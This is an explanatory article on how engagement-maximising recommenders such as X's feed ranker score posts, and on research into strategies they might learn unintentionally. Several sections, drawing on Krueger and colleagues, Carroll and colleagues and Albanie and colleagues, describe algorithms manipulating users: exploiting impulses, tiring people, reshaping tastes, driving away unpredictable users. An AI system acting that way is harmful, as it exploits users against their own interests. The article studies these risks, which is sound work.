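# Strategies a content curation algorithm might learn to maximise engagement, and what they do to users' exposure

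## How a feed is assembled and what its algorithm is rewarded for

A content curation algorithm, or recommender, is software that chooses and orders the items a social network, video service or news site shows each user. Companies mostly train it to raise engagement, meaning behaviour they can record, such as clicks, viewing time, replies and return visits. It can do this by finding a user's favourite subject faster, as its operators hoped, or by showing a post to people it will infuriate. Any regular pattern in what the algorithm shows, to whom and when, counts as a strategy if it raises the measured reward, whether or not anyone intended it.

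The strategies an algorithm can learn depend on which decisions the software makes and which number it is trained to increase. Most platforms keep both secret, but X, formerly Twitter, published much of its recommender in 2023. It was the first very large platform to do so in that much detail, according to Bekavac and Mayer's *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026). X then released a rebuilt system on 20 January 2026 (PPC Land, *X's algorithm source code drops*, 2026). Elon Musk, X's owner, had promised a new release every four weeks, but the first update listed in the code's documentation is dated 15 May (X, 2026).

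### One request, step by step

When someone opens X, a component called Home Mixer assembles their "For You" feed, according to X's documentation for the January code. It first looks up the accounts the user follows and the posts they recently liked, replied to or shared. Social Media Today reports that this history covers the last 128 posts the user engaged with.

The system next gathers candidates, the posts that might appear in the feed. A store called Thunder supplies recent posts from followed accounts. Posts from strangers come from a model called Phoenix, which turns the user's history into one list of numbers and every post into another, multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. A high total means a close match, and the closest matches go forward. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) reports that the 2023 version gathered roughly 1,500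 candidates per request, and Bekavac and Mayer give about 1,700 for the 2025 version. Social Media Today says the average X user sees 20 to 30 posts a day in the feed. Users therefore see almost none of the posts the system gathers, and a post that the gathering stage misses cannot appear, however well it would have scored.

Home Mixer then adds to each candidate details such as the author's name and the length of a video. Filters remove duplicates, posts that are too old, posts the user has already seen, and posts from accounts the user has blocked or muted.

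Phoenix also predicts what this user would do with each remaining post. The January version outputs fifteen probabilities. Eleven are for actions X welcomes: liking, replying, reposting, quoting, clicking, opening the author's profile, watching a video, enlarging a photo, sharing, lingering and following the author. The other four are for unwelcome actions: marking the post "not interested", blocking, muting and reporting. A simple formula combines the fifteen probabilities into one ranking score.

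Phoenix makes these predictions for each post separately, using the user's history but not the other candidates as input. X says it does this to keep the scores consistent and so that it can store and reuse them. X therefore has to adjust the mix of the feed after scoring, which it does in two ways. It lowers the scores of further posts by an author who already has a post among the candidates, and it adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. In the 2025 code, the second adjustment was a multiplier with a default of 0.75, though Bekavac and Mayer point out that X could override the default in production without anyone outside noticing.

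The system sorts the posts by final score, keeps the top ones, checks them a last time for deleted posts, spam and violent material, and sends the result to the phone. X's May update added the code that inserts advertisements between the posts.

In the last step, which the user doesn't see, X records which posts it served and how the user responded, then draws on that record for the next request. The record can also be used to train the next version of the model, with each post shown and the response it got as one example. X's main documentation covers how feeds are served and not how often the company retrains, but this is the standard method. Because posts that nobody saw produce no responses, the algorithm's earlier choices determine what it learns from next, a cycle researchers call a feedback loop.

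Outsiders can't confirm how closely the published code matches what X runs. Bekavac and Mayer worked backwards through about 615,000 lines of the 2025 release, from the finished feed to the sources of each decision, and found 13 points where the live system depended on a model, service, list or setting that X had left out. The components that decide filtering and ranking were among the hardest to inspect. Bekavac and Mayer also found 36 references to parameters in leftover 2023 code that the newer system never reaches, so a casual reader could easily mistake unused code for code that runs.

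Their audit doesn't cover the code X released in 2026. The August 2026 release was 10 to 15 times larger than the previous one and included the numerical weights, according to Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, though X withheld the systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules. Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, said in an interview excerpted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* that people outside the company can run the ranker themselves. They can therefore test how the published ranker behaves, but they can't verify that X uses the same one to fill real feeds.

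### The score

The formula is a weighted sum. For each action, multiply the predicted probability by a weight that says how much the company values that action, then add up:

score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

Suppose post A has a 10% chance of a like from a user and a 1% chance of a reply, while post B has a 2% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply. If likes and replies both have a weight of 1, A scores 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.11 and B scores 0.02 + 0.03 = 0.05, so A ranks higher. If the weight on replies rises to 10, A scores 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20 and B scores 0.02 + 0.30 = 0.32, so B ranks higher, even though the user, the posts and the predictions haven't changed. These two posts tie when a reply has four times the weight of a like.

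X's real weights have been well past that point. In 2023 X weighted a reply at 13.5 and a like at 0.5, a ratio of 27. Li and Gao report that X cut the reply weight to 5 in August 2026. The like weight was 0.5 at that time, if the title of a blog post on the 2026 code, *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, is right.

| Weight of a like and of a reply | Score of A | Score of B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.11 | 0.05 | A |
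| 1 and 10 | 0.20 | 0.32 | B |
| 0.5 and 13.5 (X, 2023) | 0.185 | 0.415 | B |
| 0.5 and 5 (X, August 2026) | 0.10 | 0.16 | B |

A large weight doesn't necessarily mean a large influence, because rare actions need large weights to affect the score at all. The blogger helloai, in *X just open sourced its algorithm*, gives a weight of roughly −369 for a report in the older system. If one viewer in a thousand would report a post, that weight lowers the post's score by about 0.37, which is about as much as a 74% chance of a like would raise it at the 2023 weights.

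The sum also makes every action exchangeable for every other at a fixed rate, a property that Li and Gao call engagement fungibility and build their paper on. At the 2023 weights, an extra 27 percentage points of like probability added as much to a post's score as one extra point of reply probability, so a post that nobody would answer could still reach the top on likes alone.

X says its January system has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". This describes how the model makes its predictions, but the company still decides what to reward by setting the weights, which it keeps revising. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* reports that platforms change their weights often, and that Twitter had already edited the published file once soon after the 2023 release. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick, an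 X user who reads each new release, has tracked the weight on "not interested" from −43.2 in August 2026 to −47.52, −52.272, −53.07 and, in early December, −55.72. If his readings are right, the first two changes each increased the weight's size by exactly ten per cent, which looks as if someone was adjusting it and observing the effect.

It's harder to say how much changing any one weight matters. When Li and Gao put the August weights into their simulation of X, the order of posts hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.995 with the 2023 order). Perhaps posts likely to draw replies are mostly also likely to draw likes, so many weightings would produce similar lists. But their rebuilt ranker predicts only four actions from 18 features, and Nikita Bier, until recently X's head of product, called the reply predictor the largest contributor to people seeing ragebait, in a post quoted in Engadget's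 *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (2026).

### Reward now and reward later

All fifteen of X's predictions concern what the user does with the post on the screen. An algorithm trained only on the immediate response to each item is called short-horizon, or "myopic". A long-horizon algorithm learns from total engagement over many future items or visits. Engineers usually build one with reinforcement learning, which trains it by trial and error to maximise the total reward over a sequence of actions.

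Future reward normally counts for less than present reward, and the discount factor, written γ, sets how much less. If r₀ is the engagement from this visit, r₁ from the next and so on, the algorithm tries to maximise

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Only the present visit counts when the discount factor γ is 0, but a visit next week counts almost as much when γ is close to 1.

Suppose a video service can recommend either a lurid clip or a good documentary. If it recommends the clip, the user stays for 10 minutes tonight but leaves slightly disgusted, and stays only 5 minutes on each of the next two evenings. If it recommends the documentary, the user stays for 8 minutes on all three evenings. An algorithm that counts only tonight's minutes picks the clip. If the algorithm also counts later evenings, discounted by a factor of γ per evening, the totals at γ = 0.5 are 13.75 for the clip and 14 for the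 documentary, and at γ = 0.9 they are 18.55 and 21.68. The documentary has the higher total when γ is above about 0.46.

The long horizon is better for the user in this example, but the sum includes tomorrow's minutes regardless of what causes them. A long-horizon algorithm would score just as well if it made the user more restless, or easier to please, as long as the user spent as much time on the feed.

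X's published ranker appears to be designed for the short term. It relies heavily on the user's past behaviour, but none of its outputs predicts whether the user will return tomorrow. The closest output is the predicted chance that the user will follow the author, since a follow changes later feeds. For that future benefit to count, someone has to guess its value and include it in the weight given to that prediction.

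Users' long-term behaviour can still influence the algorithm through A/B tests, in which a company randomly assigns users to version A or version B, waits, and compares the groups on some measure. Because the assignment is random, a difference larger than chance would explain is due to the algorithm. Suppose a company tries a reply weight of 5 on one group and 13.5 on another, and after a month the second group has opened the app more often. If the company then gives everyone the 13.5 weight, it has selected for return visits, even though neither version had any training signal about them.

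A/B testing acts as a second round of selection, over whole algorithms. Training fits each model to its immediate target, and the platform then uses the tests to choose which of the resulting systems to keep. Over hundreds of changes, this can push a collection of components trained on short-term targets towards behaviour that improves results over weeks, without anyone knowing why it works. The measure used to judge the tests therefore matters as much as the ranking formula, and it's usually less visible. Bekavac and Mayer note that X's 2025 release lacked experiment configurations. When critics attacked the January 2026 algorithm, the favourable figure that Social Media Today relayed from Bier was an increase in the time new users spent on the app.

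A month-long test can't detect harm that takes a year to develop. The two test groups also use the same network, so if one version provokes more arguments, people in the other group will read some of them, and the measured difference will understate the effect.

### Measuring what people see

Exposure is what the service actually shows a user, including the topics, sources, tone, variety and amount. These can change separately. For example, two people may each see a hundred posts about an election, one from three angry accounts and the other from sixty accounts with widely varying tones. Their exposure by topic is identical, but their exposure by source and tone is very different. Averages over users can also be misleading, because an average of twelve political posts each could mean that half the users saw twenty-four and the rest saw none.

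What users see on a platform also differs greatly from what exists there. In Li and Gao's dataset of 40 million posts about the 2024 US election, the average post was seen 2,108 times and the median post 17 times. The number of posts of a given kind that people write is a very poor guide to how many of them anyone reads.

Amplification is a kind of content's share of the algorithmic feed divided by its share of a stated baseline feed. If 12 posts in 100 in the algorithmic feed are about politics and 8 in 100 in the baseline feed are, the amplification of politics is 12 ÷ 8 = 1.5. A value of 1 means the shares are equal, and a value below 1 means the algorithmic feed has a smaller share of that content. Amplification doesn't include the effect of people seeing more posts overall. If the algorithmic feed also keeps people scrolling for twice as long, so that they see 200 posts instead of 100,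 they see 24 political posts instead of 8, which is three times as many.

That number depends heavily on the baseline. Experimenters often use a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. It's a natural choice because platforms have offered such feeds and people understand them, but it isn't neutral, since it favours accounts that post constantly. It also leaves out accounts the user doesn't follow, so a ratio comparing it with X's "For You" feed can't separate the effect of the new order from that of the new sources. A different baseline would also change the ratio for the same feed. If political posts make up only 4 in 100 of everything written on the platform, using all those posts as the baseline raises the ratio from 1.5 to 3.

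The choice of baseline can even change whether a platform appears to amplify posts or reduce their exposure. Li and Gao found that posts on X linking to news sources with poor records for accuracy received, on average, about a third as many views as posts linking to mainstream outlets. Compared with a baseline in which every post gets equal exposure, the platform as a whole therefore reduced their exposure. Li and Gao instead compared X's weighted sum with a scoring rule that marks a post down unless the model predicts enough replies and quotes. In their simulation, the strict version of that rule gave low-credibility posts a share of exposure about 8% smaller than the weighted sum did, so the weighted sum amplified these posts by a factor of roughly 1.09 relative to that rule.

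## How an algorithm can learn a strategy nobody intended

An algorithm can learn a strategy that nobody at the company thought of. *Unknowable Manipulators* (Albanie, Shakespeare and Gunter, 2017) gave three reasons to expect that a social network's curation algorithm would find strategies that harm users. First, the network holds a detailed record of everyone's past behaviour, and the most powerful models it can train on that record are too complicated for people to interpret. Second, it can measure how users respond to whatever it shows them, immediately and over longer periods. Third, reinforcement learning had already produced winning tactics that human players hadn't considered, such as trapping the opponent in a corner in an Atari boxing game.

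Most of the strategies Albanie and colleagues imagine are ways of selling things. An algorithm promoting an energy drink might pick out a student who is up past their usual bedtime with exams coming. A more capable one might choose content that exhausts the student, or disrupt their sleep over several weeks, so that they want the drink more. To sell dating-site memberships, an algorithm might encourage a group of friends to talk in ways that leave one of them out, then show the lonely one the advertisement. Casinos already knew that surprise rewards keep gamblers playing while they lose, and Albanie and colleagues thought an algorithm could discover the same weakness.

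The paper compares these strategies to the ways a bar owner can sell more drinks. The owner can ask customers to buy another, put up advertisements of people enjoying themselves, or hand out free salty snacks. Customers who eat the snacks get thirsty without realising that this was the point. The paper's main concern is this kind of influence, which is indirect and hard to see.

Albanie and colleagues ran no experiments, so their examples are not evidence that real feeds learn such strategies. Their closest real case is a group of companies that found by trial and error, before the 2016 US election, that targeted fake political stories got the most clicks, and then produced as many as they could. The companies' staff worked that out, and the paper argues only that a fairly simple algorithm could have done the same. The paper also doesn't explain how an algorithm would link an action to a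 much later result. A boxing program gets its result quickly, but a student who watches tiring videos tonight may buy an energy drink next week, and many training methods would never connect the two.

### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) distinguishes whether an incentive is present, revealed or pursued. An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve measured performance. It is revealed if the training method, given enough capacity and experience, would find the behaviour more often than chance. It is pursued if the trained system shows the behaviour.

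Whenever some users' clicks are easier to predict than others', a curation algorithm has an incentive to drive away the less predictable users, because its accuracy rises when they leave. An algorithm that learns only from each response as it arrives can't detect this incentive, because it gets no information about who stopped visiting. Even an algorithm that can detect the incentive may not act on it, perhaps because it's too hard to work out which articles drive people away, or because improving its predictions works better.

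Driving users away is one case of what the paper calls auto-induced distributional shift, in which an algorithm changes the data it will later receive. A news service can do this by changing who visits or what a given visitor clicks on. The effect isn't always bad. A collision alarm that works also changes its own data, by reducing collisions.

To find out which training methods reveal such incentives, Krueger and colleagues built tests with an obvious shortcut. In the supervised test, a program guesses two numbers each round. Both vary randomly around zero, and the score is the squared error, so the best guess is zero for both. But if the first guess exceeds 0.5, the second number will be exactly zero in the next round. Raising the first guess from 0 to just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to this round's expected error and removes the second number's variance from the next round's.

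Programs with ordinary training left the lever alone, as intended. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many programs side by side. After each interval, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Programs in large populations often ended up pushing the lever, even though the error measure had not changed. A program whose lever guess happened to be high had less error at the end of the interval, so the method copied it. Larger populations and shorter intervals made lever-pushing more likely.

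In the other test, a program with a discount factor of 0 played a game against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the current round's score by half a point and raises the next round's by a full point. Constant cooperation scores 0 per round, compared with −0.5 for constant defection, but a program that counts only the current round should always defect. The ordinary version did, while population-based training again produced cooperation.

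More surprisingly, so did Q-learning, which doesn't copy winners. With the discount factor at 0, this method keeps an average of what each move has earned. Because the program usually repeats its last move, it credited cooperation with points that the previous cooperation had earned. In 10 of 30 runs, it cooperated most of the time. This happened only from a favourable starting point, but it shows that setting the discount factor to 0 doesn't guarantee short-horizon behaviour.

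Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Whenever the recommender showed a type of user an article in the top position, that type's interest in the topic grew, and users who liked the top article became more likely to come back. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed the mix of users faster and shifted their interests faster and further. The simulated audience typically collapsed to a single type of user within a few hundred steps.

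Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that they built the drift into the simulation, so the drift alone proves nothing, and the relevant evidence is the difference the training method made. Recommenders from population-based training changed users more than other recommenders with the same accuracy when that accuracy was above 60%, but less when it was below. The result also held only when the audience changed faster than individual interests did.

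Their remedy, context swapping, moves each program to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a program accepts a loss now, the benefit goes to whichever rival comes next, so the copying stage is much less likely to favour that program. In both unit tests, this cut the unwanted behaviour to nearly the ordinary level. In the news simulation, it made no significant difference to the drift under population-based training, and it hampered learning when that training wasn't used. Krueger and colleagues think the method doesn't suit that setting because the copies of the audience diverge, so the best recommendations for one are no longer the best for another. This is discouraging, because any real audience would diverge in the same way.

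A real feed's algorithm could develop an unintended strategy by predicting immediate responses, by retraining on its own output, by learning to maximise engagement over a long period, or by being selected through A/B tests. These routes require very different capabilities from the software, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

### Predicting the immediate response

A model that predicts clicks or replies will use any feature of a post that improves its predictions. If posts with angry wording tend to get more replies, they get higher ranking scores. This can happen even if no part of the system represents anger or the user's mood an hour later.

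Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, find it plausible that angry content and clickbait spread partly because real systems learned to favour them, alongside network effects and ordinary supply and demand. They count it as some evidence that platforms have had to push both kinds of content down deliberately. This evidence is fairly weak, because a platform would need the same correction if its users posted and shared a lot of clickbait themselves.

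An algorithm can learn this way without optimising for later engagement, but this limits the strategies it can learn. It could learn that tired students click on energy-drink advertisements, but its training would not encourage it to tire them out first, because the later click would not be credited to the video that did so.

### Retraining on its own output

Because of the feedback loop, a recommender may learn little about a user's taste for the kinds of video it rarely shows. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied one of China's largest short-video services, with over 400 million daily users, which seems to have broken this loop by accident. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short clips telling viewers it was late and they should go to sleep. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the platform raised the ranking scores of these clips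 between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of users, and switched the boost off for each user once a reminder had appeared in their feed.

Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users from the boosted group with 100,000 from the control group. The boost changed at most one of the roughly 400 videos a user receives in a day, and about 18% of the boosted group received a reminder, compared with about 2% of the control group. The campaign was meant to get people off the app, but late-night use in the boosted group was 14.75% higher than in the control group that week, and total use was 2.18% higher. After the boost ended, late-night use stayed between 3.6% and 6.9% higher for eight weeks, and total use stayed 0.8% to 1% higher for six weeks.

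Exposure also changed over the eight weeks after the campaign. Gaming videos took up about 4.07% of recommendations in the boosted group and 3.92% in the control group, while the share for books fell by 2.4% of its usual size. Categories that had tended to appear alongside celebrity videos before the campaign gained the most. Luo and colleagues infer that the reminders revealed an interest in celebrity entertainment that the recommender had underestimated, and that the recommender then retrained on the responses.

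The researchers didn't observe the retraining itself. Viewers may have grown fonder of the app after a favourite actor spoke kindly to them. The researchers can't fully exclude this, although time spent on live streams, which lie outside the short-video recommender, didn't rise. Some other results also fit the retraining explanation somewhat poorly. Celebrity videos gained only 0.6% in share after the campaign, far less than games did. The researchers predict the largest feed changes among users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content, and the estimates peak there, but the differences between the groups aren't statistically significant. Late-night use also nearly doubled that week among people who saw a reminder because of the boost, which seems a very large effect for a clip that mostly ran under thirty seconds.

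Because the platform assigned the boost at random, the evidence is still strong that a one-week change altered feeds and usage for weeks afterwards. If the inference about retraining is right, nobody chose this result. The algorithm would have produced it by treating responses to an unusual week as information about what people like, which doesn't require a long-term objective.

### Learning over a long horizon

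Reinforcement learning can give a video credit for what the user does later. Suppose video A produces 1 unit of engagement now and 1 later, while video B produces 0.8 now and 1.3 later. With a discount factor of γ, A is worth 1 + γ and B is worth 0.8 + 1.3γ, so B is worth more when γ is above 2/3.

B's larger second number could come from a video that got the user interested in astronomy, or from the first part of a long series that people finish mainly because they've already put hours into it (an example from Carroll and colleagues). In user tampering, which researchers have studied in simulations, the later reward comes from changing the user's opinions or tastes. A similar problem arises when an algorithm learns when to send notifications rather than which video to show.

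Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2023 that YouTube, Meta and others seemed to be considering a move to long-term metrics and more powerful reinforcement learning. One of the original reasons for the move was to reduce clickbait, which a short-horizon algorithm rewards. Carroll and colleagues call this ironic, because the same change makes slower and less visible forms of manipulation possible.

Companies have reported several deployments of reinforcement learning, the earliest well before 2023, but it's easy to read too much into the term. In the best-known case, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), YouTube engineers reported in 2019 that they had put a reinforcement learning method called REINFORCE into production to choose among roughly a million videos, and they judged it by the time people spent watching. It was only one component of the recommender.

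The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes a single generative model, trained partly by reinforcement learning, that the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou uses in its two main feeds, which have 400 million daily users. In a week-long test on 5% of traffic, the model alone roughly matched the company's existing chain of systems. Adding a reward model, a second model that scores the candidate recommendations, raised time in the app by 0.54% in one feed and 1.24% in the other. Two months later, the *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) added rewards from real users' behaviour, based mainly on how long they played videos. Kwai Brazil also uses OneRec, and *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026) reports that candidates from this kind of system supplied 57% of impressions there. That figure shows how widely the architecture is used, but not how long a period its rewards cover.

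Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* that these deployments don't really optimise for the long term. They say the reinforcement learning in OneRec and a similar system, OxygenREC, trains the recommender to agree with a reward model, which is in effect the ranker. If the reward model predicts only immediate responses, the recommender still optimises for the short term. OneRec-V2's newer reward uses real behaviour, but playing time also seems to be an immediate response.

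Matveev and colleagues built a music recommender that does look ahead. It tries to maximise likes and listening over a whole session with a discount factor of 0.9, so a song ten steps later counts for about 35% of its full value. It scored better than standard methods, but only in estimates from recorded data, partly using a model in place of real listeners. The difficulty of switching training methods may explain the gap between such research and live feeds. *RecoMind* (2025), another attempt to bring reinforcement learning to large recommenders, describes the switch from ordinary training as costly, risky and resource-intensive.

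There is good public evidence that large feeds use reinforcement learning, but much less that any of them learns from how its choices affect people over weeks. Companies don't have to disclose such systems.

### Surviving A/B tests

The population-based training that Krueger and colleagues used in their simulations does quickly and automatically what a company does when it keeps whichever algorithm wins its A/B tests. Carroll and colleagues likewise suggest that repeated training, retraining and tuning could push a system towards long-term manipulative strategies, though they cite those simulations rather than records from any platform.

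The tests can detect very small advantages. On Kuaishou, according to the *OneRec Technical Report*, a gain of 0.1% in time spent in the app counts as statistically significant, as does a gain of 0.01% in a seven-day measure of user lifetime. A version could win by changing users' behaviour too slightly for any of them to notice.

On the other hand, A/B testing gives selection far fewer chances to find an odd strategy than population-based training does. Population-based training failed the unit tests mainly with large populations and short intervals, whereas engineers usually compare a few versions over days or weeks and then discuss the results. But companies keep running A/B tests for years, and each test normally keeps users with the same version throughout, so a version benefits from whatever it did to its users earlier in the test, an advantage that context swapping removes.

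Companies can also deliberately bring long-term results into training. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), Pinterest's engineers looked for actions that predict whether people will return and added rewards for them to existing models, without using reinforcement learning. Rewarding recommendations that led to downloads and screenshots raised weekly active users by 0.1%. They also tried a penalty with a one-second threshold for all users. The overall numbers improved at first, but longer measurement showed retention and engagement falling among less regular users, and the engineers then varied the threshold by type of user.

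### When a learned strategy counts as manipulation

Carroll and colleagues discuss manipulation in terms of incentive, intent, covertness and harm. They don't give a single definition because each of these four raises problems.

Incentive is the easiest to establish. As in Krueger and colleagues' work, it means that the behaviour would raise the reward in training. Incentive can't be enough on its own. For example, a program that chooses the order of maths exercises has an incentive to change what students believe, and it needs that incentive to be useful.

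Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if people can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects an objective. They make no claim about consciousness and say that designers remain responsible. The definition is meant to separate a reliable pattern from an accident, such as a harmful recommendation that an algorithm tried once at random. Intent in this sense is hard to measure because researchers don't agree on what counts as planning inside a neural network, and hardly any outsiders can inspect the networks that run feeds.

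*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) proposes inferring intention from the aims of the designers, the product or the user, or from foreseeable effects, roughly as in negligence. A company then couldn't excuse a harmful strategy just by showing that its algorithm didn't plan it.

Covertness is the degree to which people don't know how a system is trying to influence them. In Carroll and colleagues' account, people who know about the influence have been persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, object to tying manipulation this closely to secrecy. Someone being guilt-tripped often knows what is happening, and it works anyway. A notification that the user is about to lose a streak might be similar.

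Judging whether an algorithm has harmed users requires comparing it with an alternative, and it isn't clear whether that should be a chronological feed, a rival's feed or no feed at all. People's tastes also change without any algorithm, and many of the changes are good. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking users how much time they'd like to spend on a service next month, and later asking whether they approve of how they've changed. The judgement would then depend on what users say they want, but a company that earns money from their time has a reason not to ask.

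How to classify the sleep reminders depends heavily on the definition. The platform had an incentive, because its income depends on how much people use the app. Users could hardly have known that a message telling them to sleep might reshape their feeds for two months. The extra hours after 1 a.m. were probably bad for some of them and enjoyable for others. But nothing in the experiment suggests that the algorithm planned any of it, so anyone whose definition requires intent would call it an accident.

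### How strong the evidence can be

Claims about these strategies rest on very different kinds of evidence. From weakest to strongest, as evidence about a real feed, they are:

1. An incentive on paper. Someone shows that the behaviour would raise the reward, for instance by drawing a diagram in which the algorithm's choice affects the user's state and the user's state affects the reward. The exhausted student belongs here.
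2. Learning in simulation. A training method finds the strategy among artificial users, as in Krueger and colleagues' news recommender. The result depends on how the researchers made those users behave.
3. A pattern in an audit. Researchers record real feeds and find what the strategy would produce. The cause may still be the accounts people follow or what people choose to post.
4. An effect in a randomised experiment. Changing the algorithm, or what it shows, changes exposure or behaviour. The sleep-reminder study reaches this level for the effects of the boost, but not for the claim about retraining.
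5. Proof that the system exploits the user's reaction. Researchers would have to change how users react and find that the algorithm changes its choices to match. A formal test of this sort exists for user tampering.

A randomised experiment can show that a feed makes people angrier without showing that the algorithm favours posts because they make people angry. The algorithm might instead favour posts about politics, for example, which happen to make people angry. Users are angry either way, so for many purposes the difference doesn't matter, but it does matter for predicting what the algorithm will do when the posts, the users or the reward change.

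The strongest proof is rare, partly because it requires access to the live system, and Carroll and colleagues note that a company that allowed the test could expect bad publicity if the result were positive. X's 2026 releases help a little because outsiders can now run the published ranker on altered user histories, but they still can't watch it retrain on real people.

The strategies fall into seven families. The last column gives the simplest way an algorithm could learn each one, which may not be how any real system learned it.

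| Strategy family | What it acts on | Simplest route |
|---|---|---|
| Showing what people can't resist | Impulses at the moment of choice | Immediate prediction |
| Provoking anger and argument | The urge to reply | Immediate prediction |
| Repeating what already works | The record of what each user has responded to | Retraining |
| Making users easier to please | Users' tastes and opinions | Long horizon |
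| Timing and sequencing content | When people stop and when they return | Long horizon |
| Choosing who sees and answers a post | The reactions people get from each other | Immediate prediction |
| Changing what creators make and which users stay | The supply of posts and the make-up of the audience | Retraining or A/B tests |

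## Showing what people cannot resist rather than what they value

The simplest strategy is to rank posts by the immediate responses they are likely to get, but people respond to many things they'd rather not have spent time on. The software predicts clicks, while its builders hope it will identify preferences. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) describes this mistake as predicting one thing while hoping for another.

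### When more engagement means less value

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after a guest finishes it. The guest may love chips, or may have been hoping someone would take the bowl away. Refilling a bowl of salad would probably have been right, but the host can't distinguish these cases just by seeing that the bowl is empty.

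Their model splits the user into an impulsive part, system 1, and a forward-looking part, system 2, and treats system 2's judgement as what the user really wants. System 2 decides whether to open the app. But whenever an item appeals to system 1, the user goes straight on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Four quantities describe the feed:

- v̄ is the average value of an item to system 2 while it still wants more.
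- W is what the same time would be worth away from the app.
- q is the probability, after each item, that system 2 still wants more.
- p is the probability that an item appeals to system 1, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness".

A session has two phases. System 2 wants 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v̄ − W from each. After that the user leaves as soon as an item fails to tempt system 1, which takes another p/(1 − p) items on average. Each of those costs W and brings nothing. Therefore:

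expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected value to the user = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the expected value would be negative, the user stays away and both numbers are zero.

Suppose an item is worth 2, the time it takes is worth 1 elsewhere, and q is 0.8. System 2 then wants five items and gains 1 from each. The table gives the results when the company changes only how tempting the items are.

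| Moreishness (p) | Unwanted items | Session length | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | none, as the user stays away | 0 | 0 |

The company can measure session length but not value. It would see sessions double in length while the user's gain disappeared, and then the user would abruptly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the feed with the longest sessions always gives the user exactly zero value.

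Temptation isn't always bad for the user, though. Suppose more tempting items are also better, so that the average value is 2 + p. The user then does best when p is about 0.55, with sessions of 6.2 items and a value of 6.5, compared with 5 from a feed with no temptation. Sessions keep getting longer until p is about 0.90, where the user consumes 14.5 items and again gains nothing. Rising engagement is therefore a good guide to the user's benefit only until p reaches about 0.55, and session lengths don't show when that point has been passed.

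Engagement can also be a misleading measure of value when nobody is tempted. Suppose a set of short repair videos is worth 3 per item and has a q of 0.5, so the user watches two, for a net value of 4. A drawn-out series is worth 1.5 per item and has a q of 0.8, so the same user watches five items, for a net value of 2.5. Kleinberg and colleagues show that if the most engaging feed is worse for the user than the best available one, it must either be more moreish or hold the user's interest for longer with less valuable items. If little of the content is moreish and all of it has similar value, maximising engagement does the user very little harm.

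The company in this model sells no advertising and is trying to make its users happy. It harms them only because it assumes their behaviour reflects their preferences. A company that sells advertising would have even less reason to stop at the point that is best for the user.

The model may understate the harm to users because it assumes that system 2 correctly predicts how often system 1 will take over, so the user never visits when a visit would do net harm. Someone who repeatedly expects to watch for ten minutes and then watches for an hour could keep visiting even when the visits do net harm.

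### Clickbait

Readers click before they know what an article contains. Suppose 1,000 people see each of two headlines. The plain one gets 50 clicks, and 40 of those readers are glad they clicked. The teasing one gets 100 clicks, and 20 are glad. An algorithm trained on clicks ranks the teasing headline first, even though it satisfies half as many readers. It can learn to favour such headlines from their wording alone, because phrases that withhold the point of a story would predict clicks whether or not the story was any good.

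Clickbait differs a little from the bowl of chips. The guest eats the chips knowing what they are like, while the reader wanted the article that the headline seemed to promise. A one-line summary under the headline would help the reader, but a label on the bowl probably wouldn't do much for the guest. Clickbait is also easier to detect because disappointed readers leave quickly, which is one reason for platforms to measure viewing time instead of clicks. However, measuring viewing time doesn't address content that people keep watching against their better judgement.

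It's hard to say how much of the clickbait in real feeds is there because an algorithm learned to favour it, since publishers can see their own click figures and might write teasing headlines even if no algorithm favoured them.

### Compulsive viewing

*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) summarises a 2020 experiment that provides the best measurement of unwanted use. The researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook advertisements and had them install an app that recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. A random group could also set daily time limits for each app, which took effect the next day. In this group, 89% used the limits without being paid to, and the group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. On average, they were willing to pay $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks.

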